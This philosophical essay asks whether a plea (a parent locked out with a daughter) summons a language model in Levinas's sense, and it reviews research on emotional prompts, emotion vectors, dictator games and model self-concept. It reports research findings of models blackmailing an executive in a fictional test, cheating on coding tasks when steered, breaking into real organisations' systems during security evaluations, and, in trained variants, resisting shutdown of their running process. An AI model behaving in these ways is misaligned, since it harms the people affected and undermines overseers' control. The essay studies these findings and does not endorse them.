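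Images go through a similar process. A common method cuts the picture into small squares. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. An encoder turns each square into a vector, and attention then relates the squares to one another and to the words. Video is processed as a series of pictures, usually a selection of its frames.

Levinas's remark about eye colour reads like an objection to the camera, since an image encoder starts with only colours. A system that outputs "adult, child, doorway, night" produces the kind of inventory he contrasted with meeting a face. The camera may even make things worse by adding the parent's skin and clothes to what would otherwise be only their words.

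Human sight also begins with light on a retina, yet Levinas did not conclude that people who see cannot meet anyone. He objected to seeing only a person's features. Unlike typing, the camera can show the daughter even if nobody mentions her, and it might show her hunched against the door. If being a face depends on exposure, as the backs at the Lubianka suggest, a picture of the child conveys more of it than the words "with my daughter". The camera is therefore of some use in showing people who haven't spoken. But the 196 squares are still not a face, because a photograph from last winter would produce the same vectors even if nobody were cold tonight.

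A voice has a better claim than a photograph, mainly because of timing. A live speaker can interrupt an answer, change their mind mid-sentence, or say "no, listen". This is the quickest form of attendance, and a photograph has none. A voice also carries sounds the speaker didn't choose to make, which Pinchevski valued in recordings.

Voice systems can lose both advantages. Many of them treat a silence of a second or so as the end of a turn, so a parent who stops to cry may hear the chatbot start answering half a question. A system can also turn the tremor into the label "distressed", which is one more piece of data about the parent. If the encoder handles the parent's accent badly, the system may miss some of their words, when typing would have delivered them all. Someone who is calm enough to type in a language they write well may convey more by typing.

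### Traces in the training text

Before the model received the parent's plea, developers had trained it on enormous amounts of text, including letters, forum posts and messages from people who were asking for help. Levinas held that the saying leaves a trace in the said. A defender of the model could therefore argue that it perhaps carries traces of those people's saying, and that the parent's plea reaches something earlier pleas have shaped.

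Training gives this argument some support. The model processes a passage from the collection and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Suppose a woman once wrote "Please help me" on a housing forum, and after "Please" the model gave "help" a probability of 0.2. Its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.61. The training program then calculates how each of the model's billions of parameters, its adjustable numbers, contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly to reduce it. The woman's post has therefore made a very small change to the model, which will give "help" a slightly higher probability the next time it processes the passage.

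Later texts don't simply wipe out that change. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* compares language models to palimpsests, old manuscripts on which earlier writing shows faintly under later writing. Every training example leaves a mark, and the early marks are fainter. Researchers can test for this pattern by checking whether a model gives higher probabilities to texts that came later in its training.

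The marks are not yet traces in Levinas's sense. The forum post meets his condition that somebody passed, because a person wrote it. But the researchers use the marks to infer which texts went into the model, which makes them clues, and Levinas distinguished clues from traces. Everything the researchers recover this way belongs to what Levinas calls the said, the content of speech as distinct from the act of addressing someone.

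A second difficulty is that a model's parameters change most consistently in response to whatever recurs in training, so the model learns best what pleas have in common, such as a fact about the home, a mention of a child, or the word "please". These patterns leave out the individual, and the saying, which is one person's turning to another, is not among them. A model sometimes memorises a particular text and can reproduce it word for word, but then it has only the person's words, as the colleague did with the transcript the next morning.

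The defender can answer by comparing a model's parameters to a worn stone step. Thousands of people have hollowed out the step, each removing a few grains, and nobody could tell which part of the hollow any one of them made. Yet a person who notices the step may feel close to the people who walked on it. Levinas would have had trouble denying this, since he listed trampled places among the things to which tenderness spreads. If a step can keep a trace of people whom nobody can tell apart, it is hard to see why parameters could not.

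*Does Writing have a Future?* suggests a further reply. It argues that language models reveal the limits of logocentrism, the habit of treating writing as a substitute for a speaker who guarantees what it means. On this view, anyone who insists that a real trace must lead back to a living voice is repeating the prejudice that Derrida found in Levinas. This would be a good reply if the question were what a text means. But Levinas needs somebody behind the words because that person may be hungry or without shelter, and giving up logocentrism doesn't meet those needs.

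The defender also has to say how the traces affect what the model writes. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi thinks these models combine patterns into an internal "representational world", which has the unity of a structure and not of a self, and denies that their output merely derives from human language. If that is right, a sympathetic reply to the parent is newly put together, and it would be misleading to hear the woman from the forum in it. If Fazi is wrong and the reply only echoes human language, it echoes the people who answered pleas at least as much as those who made them.

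So a trace may survive in a model in the weak sense that it survives in the worn step. That gives a reason to respect the people whose words went into the training text, most of whom were writing to somebody else, but it does much less for the family outside. Unlike the step, the model responds differently to the parent because of earlier pleas, but what it learned from them is how to predict such exchanges. The parent's own message came after the training and reaches the model as eighteen tokens in tonight's text. If the message bears a trace, that trace is the parent's alone.

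## How do language models respond to pleas?

Once the model has processed the eighteen tokens, the reply is what matters to the parent. Researchers have mostly studied such replies indirectly, by adding emotional wording to requests that weren't pleas, giving models money to divide, or looking inside a model while it processed someone's bad news. Each method tests only part of what a plea involves.

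### "This is very important to my career"

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), Li and colleagues reported that models gave better answers when ordinary test questions included emotional sentences such as "This is very important to my career." Nobody's career depended on the answers, so that sentence was pure rhetoric by Levinas's standard.

Later tests found much smaller effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short first-person sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question, leaving the question unchanged. One such sentence, "I feel like crying over this mess", came before a multiple-choice question about saving up for a holiday. On school arithmetic problems, a DeepSeek model scored 94.97% with no added sentence and 95.07% with a frightened one.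 Paraphrasing the problems lowered the same model's score to as little as 88.36%. Changing "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" made little difference to answers on medical questions, and sentences written by graduate students had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

This stability is mostly good. The answer to a sum doesn't depend on whether the person asking is frightened, and a model that calculated better for distressed people would serve everyone else worse. Scores varied most on questions about social situations, where feelings can affect the answer, but the same emotion raised one model's scores and lowered another's.

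Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to pick an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion every time. The program chose sadness or anger based on what had raised scores before, roughly as a person might change the child's age to suit each reader.

Patel and Liang (2026) found in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* that positive emotional language made a model's answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic, with the model more inclined to agree with users or flatter them. A parent who wrongly believes that the landlord was within his rights needs to be corrected, and a sycophantic model is less likely to do that.

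All these tests added expressions of feeling to questions that had correct answers without them. The parent's message has no separate question, because being locked out is what the parent wants help with. An accuracy score is therefore of little use for judging a reply to the parent.

### Deciding what to give

Some studies let a model decide how much another party receives. Many use the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. The recipient has no power, so the game seems to test how a model responds to Levinas's destitute Other.

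*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models between 5 and 15 dollars to divide and compared a neutral condition with one that induced sadness. Models that reason at length before answering gave more in the sad condition, as people do. Other models were less consistent. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed by one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Slight variations in a prompt can significantly change what models decide, so *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) tested several neutral wordings of each task.

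In *Sparks of Rationality*, the sad player is the giver. The recipient is only "the other player", who has no name or stated need and never speaks. The money isn't the model's, so the model gives up nothing by being generous. The games therefore show how a model divides a sum when nobody has asked it for help.

The model in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) plays a customer service agent who may offer a dissatisfied customer a goodwill gesture, a refund or compensation. Its instructions allow a refund only if the company didn't deliver what it promised, the product was defective, or the problem was severe. They also tell the model to consider the customer's emotion, but emotion isn't one of the grounds for a refund. This protects customers who are bad at complaining. It also means the customer's distress can affect how the agent words its reply without changing what the customer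 gets.

A sympathetic reply from a language model tells the recipient little about whether help is coming. In a transcript from *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a customer refuses to send photos and demands a refund. In reasoning the customer doesn't see, the model writes that it can't authorise a voucher without evidence, that the conversation is in "phase 5" of appeasement, and that it needs to maintain empathy. It then apologises, thanks the customer for being honest, and promises to proceed with the refund request. Tired human agents probably work in much the same way.

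### Emotion vectors

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing a reply. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, without using the word for the emotion. It wrote twelve stories per emotion on each of a hundred topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its internal vectors for each emotion. Subtracting the average across all the emotions from the average for "desperate" gives a direction that represents desperation in particular. They also removed some variation that appeared in neutral conversations, and called the results emotion vectors.

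They could then measure how strongly any new text activated each of these vectors. In one test message, a user has been out of work for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. The message activated the "desperate" vector, although it doesn't contain the word "desperate". All twelve messages in the set, including one about tea and rain, activated the "loving" vector.

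In another message, a user feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector's activation rose, although the user still sounded happy. The vectors therefore track what a situation means and not just its emotional words, which matters for the parent's message because it doesn't name any feelings.

The model's activations just before a reply predicted the reply's emotional tone better than those at the end of the user's message did, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59. In eight messages where a good reply would differ in tone from the user, the two sets of activations were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so the activations before the reply were not a copy of the user's mood.

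To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues added or subtracted them while the model was running, which researchers call steering. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely disagreed and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. Adding the "loving" vector made the reply warmer but no more responsible, as the model called the paintings a profound gift. With the "calm" vector subtracted, it swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. In general, adding "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher.

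The blackmail experiments bear even more closely on pleas. An AI assistant in a fictional company reads e-mails and learns that the executive with power over its future is having an affair. In one version, an earlier snapshot of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. In another version, a colleague has seen the executive with the other woman, and he begs the colleague to keep it private because his marriage would be destroyed. The model represented his desperation quite accurately, with the "desperate" vector rising sharply as it processed his plea. The vector was high again when the model planned to use the affair he was desperate to hide as leverage against him.

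Steering can also change behaviour without leaving any sign in the text. On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector suppressed and about 70% of the time with it added. Some of the replies written with the vector added read quite calmly.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion, and say that these don't imply that the model has subjective experience. They found no lasting mood. The vectors mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation. The same vectors are active for the user, the assistant and characters in a story, so "desperate" would be active for the parent and for a parent in a novel.

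Other groups have found similar directions in other models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) used them to change emotional tone in several languages. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found them in models with as few as 124 million parameters, though steering sometimes made a model switch to Chinese or produce emoji.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compared steering two Qwen2.5 models along a pleasant–unpleasant direction with steering them in random directions. Before the researchers removed noise from the pleasant–unpleasant direction, the most effective random direction changed the models' judgements of sentiment more than it did. A change in behaviour after steering therefore doesn't by itself prove that a direction is labelled correctly.

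### Counting mentions of other people

In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) tried to measure something that sounds close to Levinas's subject by running more than 600 simulations. In each, ten agents, all using the same model, talked for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator moved the group from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming, threats of exclusion and tests of loyalty. The agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write private monologues. Fukui tested four models in Japanese and English. Some groups received no ethical instructions, and others received rules, rules with reasons, or a description of a thoughtful and empathetic group member.

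Fukui's Other-Recognition Index adds up how often an agent mentions other agents by name and how often it refers to their particular circumstances, histories or statements. It is based on T. M. Scanlon's theory that morality concerns what we can justify to one another, rather than on Levinas. The last two columns adjust for how much the agents wrote.

| Model | Japanese | English | Japanese, per 1,000 characters | English, per 1,000 characters |
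|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285.7 | 265.3 | 6.10 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 114.9 | 122.6 | 5.05 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.0 | 54.0 | 3.25 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.6 | 71.8 | not available | not available |

Claude's large lead is partly due to writing more. In English, each Claude agent wrote about 112,000 characters and each Qwen agent about 45,000, and Qwen scores slightly higher when the scores are corrected for length. The corrected scores can be compared only within a language, because a Japanese character carries more meaning than an English one.

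Only Llama differed strikingly between languages. Its agents hardly ever referred to one another as individuals in Japanese, but in English they did so more often than GPT-4o mini's agents. Japanese speakers often omit a name that is clear from the context, but this can't fully explain the difference, since the other three models showed no such drop. Fukui had no figures for the length of Llama's output, so he couldn't rule out that its agents wrote less in Japanese. In English, 68.5% of Llama's references to others treated them as means to an end, judging by phrases such as "need him to".

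The index counts words in a transcript, so it measures the said. It can't detect whether an agent was turning to anyone, and the others in these groups were programs anyway. It would also rank replies to the parent oddly. "You have told us that your landlord has changed the locks" would earn a point for citing a particular circumstance. "Are you both warm enough?" might earn none because it contains no name and repeats nothing the parent wrote, though most people would rather receive it.

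Fukui calls the index a coarse starting point and would probably accept much of this. Fukui is a psychiatrist with twenty years' experience of treating sexual offenders, and has met patients who describe their victims' feelings fluently but don't change. GPT-4o mini behaved a little like them, in that it repeated the wording of its ethical instructions more faithfully than any other model but scored low on recognising others. But the index would also rise with fluent talk about other people's feelings, so it can't distinguish those patients from the ones who have changed.

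### Is anybody there?

In *Totality and Infinity*, Levinas describes expression as bearing witness to oneself and guaranteeing that witness, so it needs no outside guarantee. A neighbour who opens the door to a parent may doubt the parent's story, but not that the parent exists. Someone reading typed words may doubt both, because the words could come from a tester, a novelist or a program.

In a 2003 footnote, Introna observed that people who receive appeals on a screen can't always tell whether a human being or an "autonomous programme" sent them. He asked whether this matters and whether a machine has a face, and mentioned that the philosopher Luciano Floridi had argued for a post-human morality, but he didn't pursue the question. Introna had human recipients in mind. Language models routinely receive invented pleas, and some of the people who write them try hard to make them convincing.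 *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how models treat users in distress, used a program instructed to imitate such users. The program had to write flat, unpolished messages like those people really type, never remark on the chatbot, and reveal hints of trouble gradually.

A model can also go wrong by treating a plea as part of a story. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion chatbots, which play a character for the user. In one exchange, a middle-aged man simulated by another model told a chatbot playing a friend about behaviour that pointed to suicide. The reply began with a character's chest tightening, went on like a passage from a novel, and gave him no way to reach help. Nobody was in danger, but the chatbot had no way to detect that, and a real man who wrote the same words could have received the same reply.

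Models sometimes produce signs that they suspect a test, and in one case this suspicion went with better behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for their blackmail experiments because the final version was too aware of being evaluated to ever blackmail anyone.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In an assessment of such incidents, Anthropic explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The false description may not fully explain the break-ins, because the models also ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released versions.

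These results are consistent if a model can regard a situation as unreal in two ways. It may process the situation as a test, in which somebody will judge the reply, or as a game, in which nobody can get hurt. The parent might get a careful answer with the number of a housing charity in the first case, and a scene in a story in the second. Either way, a good score on invented pleas would not guarantee a good reply to a real one unless the model treated real and invented pleas alike.

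The security incidents suggest a more specific danger. Suppose a developer forgets to delete a hidden line saying that all users are simulated. The parent writes, "This isn't a test, we're really outside." A model that relied on the hidden line might treat this correction as part of the simulation.

### What each mistake costs

A model can treat a real plea as invented or an invented plea as real. Let *p* be the probability that a plea is real, *L* the harm of failing to act on a real one, and *c* the harm of acting on an invented one. Acting does less expected harm than not acting when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*).

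How probable a plea must be before a model should act as if it were real depends heavily on the action. If a helpful reply to a tester wastes 1 unit, and a useless reply to a family outdoors does 99 units of harm, the model should reply as if the plea were real whenever the probability is above 1%. Even serious doubt about a message therefore hardly ever justifies an unhelpful first reply. If booking an unneeded hotel room with a charity's money does 100 units of harm, and a night outdoors does 300, the threshold for booking is 25%. Sending the police to what may be a novelist's flat would need a higher threshold still.

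There is good evidence that many such messages are real. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to chatbots during a mental health crisis, 32% of survey respondents said they had no professional or peer available at the time. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems and found that they had most often turned to a chatbot because they thought telling another person would have bad consequences for them, not because care was unavailable. Someone with that worry may well stop writing if the chatbot asks for proof. A better question is "Where are you now, and is there anywhere warm nearby?", because answering it helps a real parent and does no harm if the parent is invented.

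Levinas might object that *p* turns the parent into a statistic. The objection is weaker because a model that receives only this text can't yet distinguish the parent from the charity's trainer or anyone else who sends it, though the parent's next message may make that possible. The calculation is therefore about a policy for all those senders and for others who may need the hotel room, which makes it a question of justice in Levinas's sense.

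### An experiment on address

An experiment could keep the facts fixed and change only how they reach the model. It might use the following three messages.

- First-person plea: "My landlord has changed the locks and I'm outside with my daughter. Please help me."
- Third-person report: "A tenant's landlord has changed the locks and she's outside with her daughter. She is asking for help."
- Labelled fiction: "In a short story, a tenant says: 'My landlord has changed the locks and I'm outside with my daughter. Please help me.'"

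Researchers would need many situations besides this one, several wordings of each message, and many replies to each wording, since small changes in phrasing can affect the result. They could give the model a limited number of emergency room vouchers and count how many it offered. People who couldn't see the original message could judge whether each reply contained a step someone could take tonight.

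*What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models reply to first-person and third-person accounts of ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold. The researchers sent 24 prompts, half in each person, to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. Replies built on the narrator's own interpretation in 36% of first-person cases and 19% of third-person ones, and replaced it with another confident interpretation in 8% and 17%. Advice that took one interpretation for granted was about equally common, at 89% and 86%. The study had only 72 replies, all coded by one author, and the paired situations were comparable rather than identical. It did not test fictional accounts, and its narrators wanted help interpreting a situation rather than material help such as a place to sleep.

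Research on sycophancy supports the same conclusion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) presented the same opinion either as the user's own or as a third person's. Models deferred more to the opinion when it was presented as the user's own, according to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). *BASIL* (2025) also found that a user's stated belief shifted models' predictions much more than a third party's did. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), models rated distressing situations as less unpleasant and less unfair when they considered a person in them than when they imagined being that person.

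So the first-person plea would probably get a different reply than the report would. This could be because the model is more helpful to the person writing, or only because it is more agreeable to them. Counting vouchers would help distinguish these explanations, since agreeing with the parent about the landlord doesn't use one up.

The fiction condition is harder to interpret because the label changes more than the address. It also indicates that nobody is outside. A model that offers vouchers in response to the plea but not the story has used that information correctly. A model that offers them in both cases has either missed the label or allowed for people sometimes saying "it's for a story" when it isn't. Emotion vectors wouldn't show which, because Sofroniew and colleagues derived them from stories.

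A larger effect of the first person is not necessarily better. A model that gave much more to people who say "I" would favour those who can write for themselves over those whom somebody else has to mention, like the daughter, who is in the third person in every version.

The experiment could show how much the form of address affects the help a model gives. It couldn't show that the model was answering anyone, because that also depends on what it means to be summoned. The researchers would also have written the first-person pleas themselves, so those messages would be unlabeled fiction.

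## Is responding to a plea the same as being summoned by it?

A good reply from a language model shows that a plea had an effect on the model, but not that the plea put it under an obligation. An automatic door opens for a parent with a pushchair, and nobody thinks the door was obliged to open. A model responds far more flexibly than a door, and its reply may be exactly what the person needs, but neither fact establishes an obligation.

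### Two questions about machines and faces

Most philosophers who apply Levinas to machines ask whether a machine has a face for us, so that we might owe it something. The parent's case raises the reverse question of whether our face reaches a machine, so that the machine might owe us something.

Lindia (2023), in *Phenomenology of the Turing test*, compares how an AI's language and another person's appear to us. The AI's words seem to come from existing code, whereas a person's words come from someone outside us. *Artificial intelligence and the future of otherness* (2025) asks what kind of other an AI can be for a human being, with social robots and artificial companions in mind. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Beyond Turing*, describe a young Canadian man, Joshua, who talked to a chatbot based on his dead fiancée's conversations. He knew, at least to some extent, that he was playing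 a game, yet the exchanges changed him deeply. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that the relationship itself made the chatbot, "Jessica", a kind of subject, though only a projected one. All their evidence is about Joshua, and none of it bears on whether his grief could oblige the program to do anything.

The two questions can have different answers. If the parent's daughter were a baby, she would have a claim on anyone who found her on the step, but she would owe nobody anything. Having a face therefore doesn't make someone answerable. It is harder to imagine something that could owe the parent help but could not itself be wronged. In *Umjetna inteligencija u kontekstu Levinasove etike lica*, a Croatian thesis on AI and Levinas's ethics of the face, Rusan (2023) wonders whether we would need one ethics for technological beings, another for human beings, and a third for meetings between the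 two, but leaves the question open.

Levinas was reluctant to discuss anyone's responsibility except his own. When Nemo asked him whether the other person isn't also responsible for me, he answered, "Perhaps, but that is his affair." Taken strictly, nobody can confirm from the outside that the human volunteer has been summoned, let alone that a model has. But people still have to decide whom to hold to account when a family spends the night outdoors. That is a question of justice, and it is reasonable to ask it about a model too.

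### The argument from irreplaceability

A follower of Levinas could argue as follows that the parent's plea doesn't summon a model.

1. A summons singles out someone whose place nobody else can take.
2. Whoever receives it can refuse to help but can't decline to be concerned, so they have to answer for a refusal.
3. A company can copy a model, swap it for another during a conversation, or retrain it to respond differently, and afterwards nothing remains that still owes the parent an answer.
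4. Only someone who remains bound by a reply can answer for it.

It follows that the model's reply is an output, and that the model doesn't answer for it.

Levinas means that I am irreplaceable because I can't pass on my having been asked, even if someone else can take over the work. Helplines replace people all the time. If the volunteer's shift ends at ten, a colleague takes over the chat and may do the job better. But if the volunteer goes home without telling the colleague about the daughter, the volunteer has failed the family, whatever the colleague then does.

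A person can be unique in this sense even if someone else is identical to them. Suppose someone duplicated the volunteer atom for atom, and each of the two had a different family waiting in a chat. The existence of an identical volunteer would not excuse either of them from replying to their own family. The Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin similarly held that I am answerable for my acts because nobody else can occupy my place at this moment. *Dialog-IA*, which applies Bakhtin's theory to chatbots, concludes that human beings must take ethical responsibility for using and creating them. Yet the idea of a unique place seems to support the case that the model is summoned, since only one run of it is processing the parent's conversation.

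The order of the argument is also a problem. In *Otherwise than Being*, the summons makes me unique, so I am not unique before I receive it. *Noción de subjetividad lingüistica en Levinas*, a Spanish article, finds the structure of the subject in responsibility and the saying rather than in being or knowledge. If that is right, irreplaceability describes what being summoned is like, and it can't also be a condition that a model has to meet before it can be summoned.

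### What is the parent talking to?

We need to know what there is to copy before we can ask whether copying defeats uniqueness within one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates for a language model's mind, if it has one. The model in general is an abstract function, and it doesn't change as the parent writes. A particular piece of hardware does change, but successive messages may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and one processor may handle many people's conversations at once. Neither candidate fits what seems to be replying to this parent.

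Beckmann and Butlin prefer the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computing takes place. This is a problem if a router switches models halfway through, because the parent would have dealt with two instances. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this by tying the interlocutor to the conversation's memory thread, so the parent keeps the same interlocutor when the model changes.

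According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that no one persists through the conversation, because successive steps of the computation share only the transcript and similar weights. He calls the impression that someone does the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention carries much more from one token to the next than the transcript contains. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. By the same arithmetic, the last of the parent's eighteen tokens would have 10,880 links to the others.

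This is a good reply to Birch, because it shows that the parts of a conversation are closely connected inside the model. But that connection doesn't show that the model is obligated to the person making the plea. The steps of a long tax calculation also depend on one another, and the calculation has no obligation to the taxpayer.

So copying doesn't rule out uniqueness within one conversation. Many chatbots have a button that generates a second reply to the same message. If the first reply suggests a hostel and the second a law centre, two runs have started from the same plea. If either could be summoned, both could, just as both duplicate volunteers could. The more serious problem arises when the parent keeps one reply and the software drops the other. A volunteer whose chat goes to a colleague is still the person the parent asked, but nothing comparable seems to remain when the software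 drops a run.

Moran, a blogger at *The Times of Israel*, turns this into a general principle. He argues that a system loses nothing if people can copy, reset or restore it without injury, and that an agent is responsible because it "cannot withdraw" from the consequences of what it does. The principle is too strong as stated. If doctors could restore injured people from backups, those people would still owe their debts. And a volunteer who has forgotten the chat by morning is still answerable, since someone can remind them and they can phone the café.

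The software can also remind a model by giving it last night's transcript, and the model may then write that it should have asked about the daughter. But it would probably apologise just as readily for a reply that a developer had inserted under the "assistant" label. A volunteer who read a colleague's transcript might be sorry for the family but wouldn't say "I should have asked." The model's apology seems to depend on the text's label rather than on who wrote the reply. This is better evidence for the claim that nothing remains bound than the fact that engineers can copy files. The evidence could change if developers built models that reliably kept track of their own past actions.

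### What models say about themselves

Asking the model whether it is replaceable is no use, because training can change how it describes itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to give different accounts of what their "I" refers to. They used 1,200 short dialogues for each account, none of which mentioned wishes or values. One version learned to identify with its parameters, and another with the process running at that moment.

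Before this training, the models called an identical deployment "me" in fewer than 1% of responses, and in 47% they approved of shutting down the current deployment and giving its work to the identical one. In versions that identified with their parameters, these figures rose to 70% and 74%. Versions that identified with the running process called the identical deployment "me" in 0% of responses, and they rejected a proposal to end that process 52 percentage points more often than the original models did.

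A chatbot that told the parent "I exist only for this conversation" might therefore be repeating what it learned from 1,200 examples. Its resistance to replacement wouldn't show that the parent had summoned it, because for Levinas, another person's need interrupts the effort to go on existing. He writes in *Otherwise than Being* that "the word I means here I am, answering for everything and for everyone". Hao and Ho studied what a model takes itself to be and what it tries to keep, and a model could give a consistent account of both without answering for anything.

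The people who use a chatbot also don't need to settle what it is. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that when users say a reply sounds like Claude, they are recognising a character, not identifying a technical entity that has persisted. This account works well for style. But if the chatbot wrote last night that it would keep looking for a room, the parent needs to know this morning whether anything kept looking, and they can't learn that from a familiar tone.

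### Declining, explaining and apologising

In one sense a language model can't decline to be concerned by a plea, because the software runs it on whatever text arrives, just as a pocket calculator can't decline a sum. Levinas means instead that a person can't escape another's demand, even though they can ignore it. A neighbour who hears someone knocking for help and turns up the television is still subject to the demand. The refusal counts as the neighbour's own only because the neighbour can't escape the demand but can ignore it.

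A model can write a refusal, and when it refuses badly, the company looks for the cause in the instructions or the training and corrects it. Charities also retrain volunteers who handle chats badly, but the parent can resent the volunteer, ask for an apology and decide whether to accept it. These responses would be out of place if the volunteer had been sleepwalking. Many people have sworn at a chatbot, but most sense that these responses are out of place there too.

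*Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that language models can produce only rote apologies, because they lack the capacities an apology requires and aren't the right kind of agent to perform its moral function. Suppose the model sends the family to a café that has already closed, then apologizes and gives them the address of another. The address is useful. The apology adds politeness, but it doesn't commit the model to being more careful with the next family, whose conversation it will probably process without any record of this one.

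A defender might point out that the model can explain why it chose the first café. By Plato's standard, it does much better than a written speech. But the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* questions whether giving reasons still indicates responsibility. Until recently, everyone who could give reasons for an action could also be held responsible for it, so we treated the first ability as a sign of the second. Language models give reasons fluently, which may mean only that this sign is no longer reliable. The post reasonably treats the matter as unsettled. Levinas's idea of attendance also combined the two, since a speaker who came to the aid of their words could both explain them and take responsibility for them. Because the two had always gone together, Levinas had no need to say which mattered more.

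### The relational reply

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, would object to the whole argument. Some commentators dismiss language models as nothing new, others warn that they deceive us, and a few see real intelligence in them. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think all three camps share Plato's distinction between appearance and reality. They find the same distinction in John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. To people outside the room he seems to understand it, and Searle wants us to look behind that appearance.

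They propose dropping the distinction between appearance and reality. Following Nietzsche, they don't want to prize appearances over reality, since that would keep the opposition and only reverse it. They describe a chat as a process in which the user, the program, the developer and the company all take part, and which produces meaning as it goes along. In their view, nobody has to establish what the program really is before asking ethical questions about it. They suggest starting from ethics "in the style of Levinas", and they extend responsibility to "other forms of non-human otherness".

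On this view, anyone who argues from irreplaceability is looking for somebody behind the reply who isn't there. The objection has some force, because Levinas refused to make my obligation depend on a list of the other person's properties, and the parent trusts the volunteer's words without first examining the volunteer's inner life.

But Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are mainly asking how people should treat and develop these systems, and their approach changes when we use it to ask whether a system is answerable to people. Joshua takes a burden on himself when he decides to treat Jessica as someone who matters, whereas a parent or company that decides to treat the model as answerable assigns the burden to the model, and deciding this doesn't make the model able to carry it. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since someone who is too considerate towards a machine may waste an evening, but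 a family that wrongly believes somebody has taken charge may stop looking for help.

If ethics comes before ontology, as Levinas argues, I shouldn't wait for proof about the stranger at my door before I help. But that priority doesn't require me to assume, without proof, that somebody else is already helping.

A defender of the relational view could answer that we hold children responsible before they fully are, and that this is partly how they become so. A four-year-old whom adults expect to say sorry eventually means it. Perhaps models could become answerable in the same way. That can't be ruled out, but the practice works with children because the same child is there the following week, remembers the scolding, and gradually starts to scold herself. A correction to a chatbot usually affects only one conversation. If the company later uses the correction in training, it will slightly change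 a model that many other people use, but the model won't have learned that it let a particular person down.

The disagreement affects how chatbots should be presented. Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026), in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, want chatbots to stop seeming human. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel accept that a label saying "just a machine" seems sensible and honest, but object that it relies on the Platonic distinction they reject. *Speaking to No One* (2026) argues that when systems simulate another person's presence without the conditions for it, they create tensions that information alone can't resolve. Joshua's case supports this, since he knew what Jessica was. A label would be less useful to the parent than the sentence "I haven't contacted anyone about you," which lets the parent know to keep trying and is true or false whether or not one accepts the Platonic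 distinction.

### Are the critics just defending speech?

In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel accuses critics of language models of repeating the old preference for speech over writing. They complain that a model arranges words without knowing what it is talking about, which he sees as the same complaint Socrates made about writing. He thinks authors' authority was always a social invention. He follows Roland Barthes, who held that a text's unity lies "not in its origin but in its destination", and concludes that readers make a chatbot's text meaningful by reading it.

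The charge doesn't fit the argument from irreplaceability, which doesn't involve a voice. A volunteer who communicates with the parent only by typing can still be summoned and can answer for the reply. The argument against the model would apply equally to a machine that spoke aloud.

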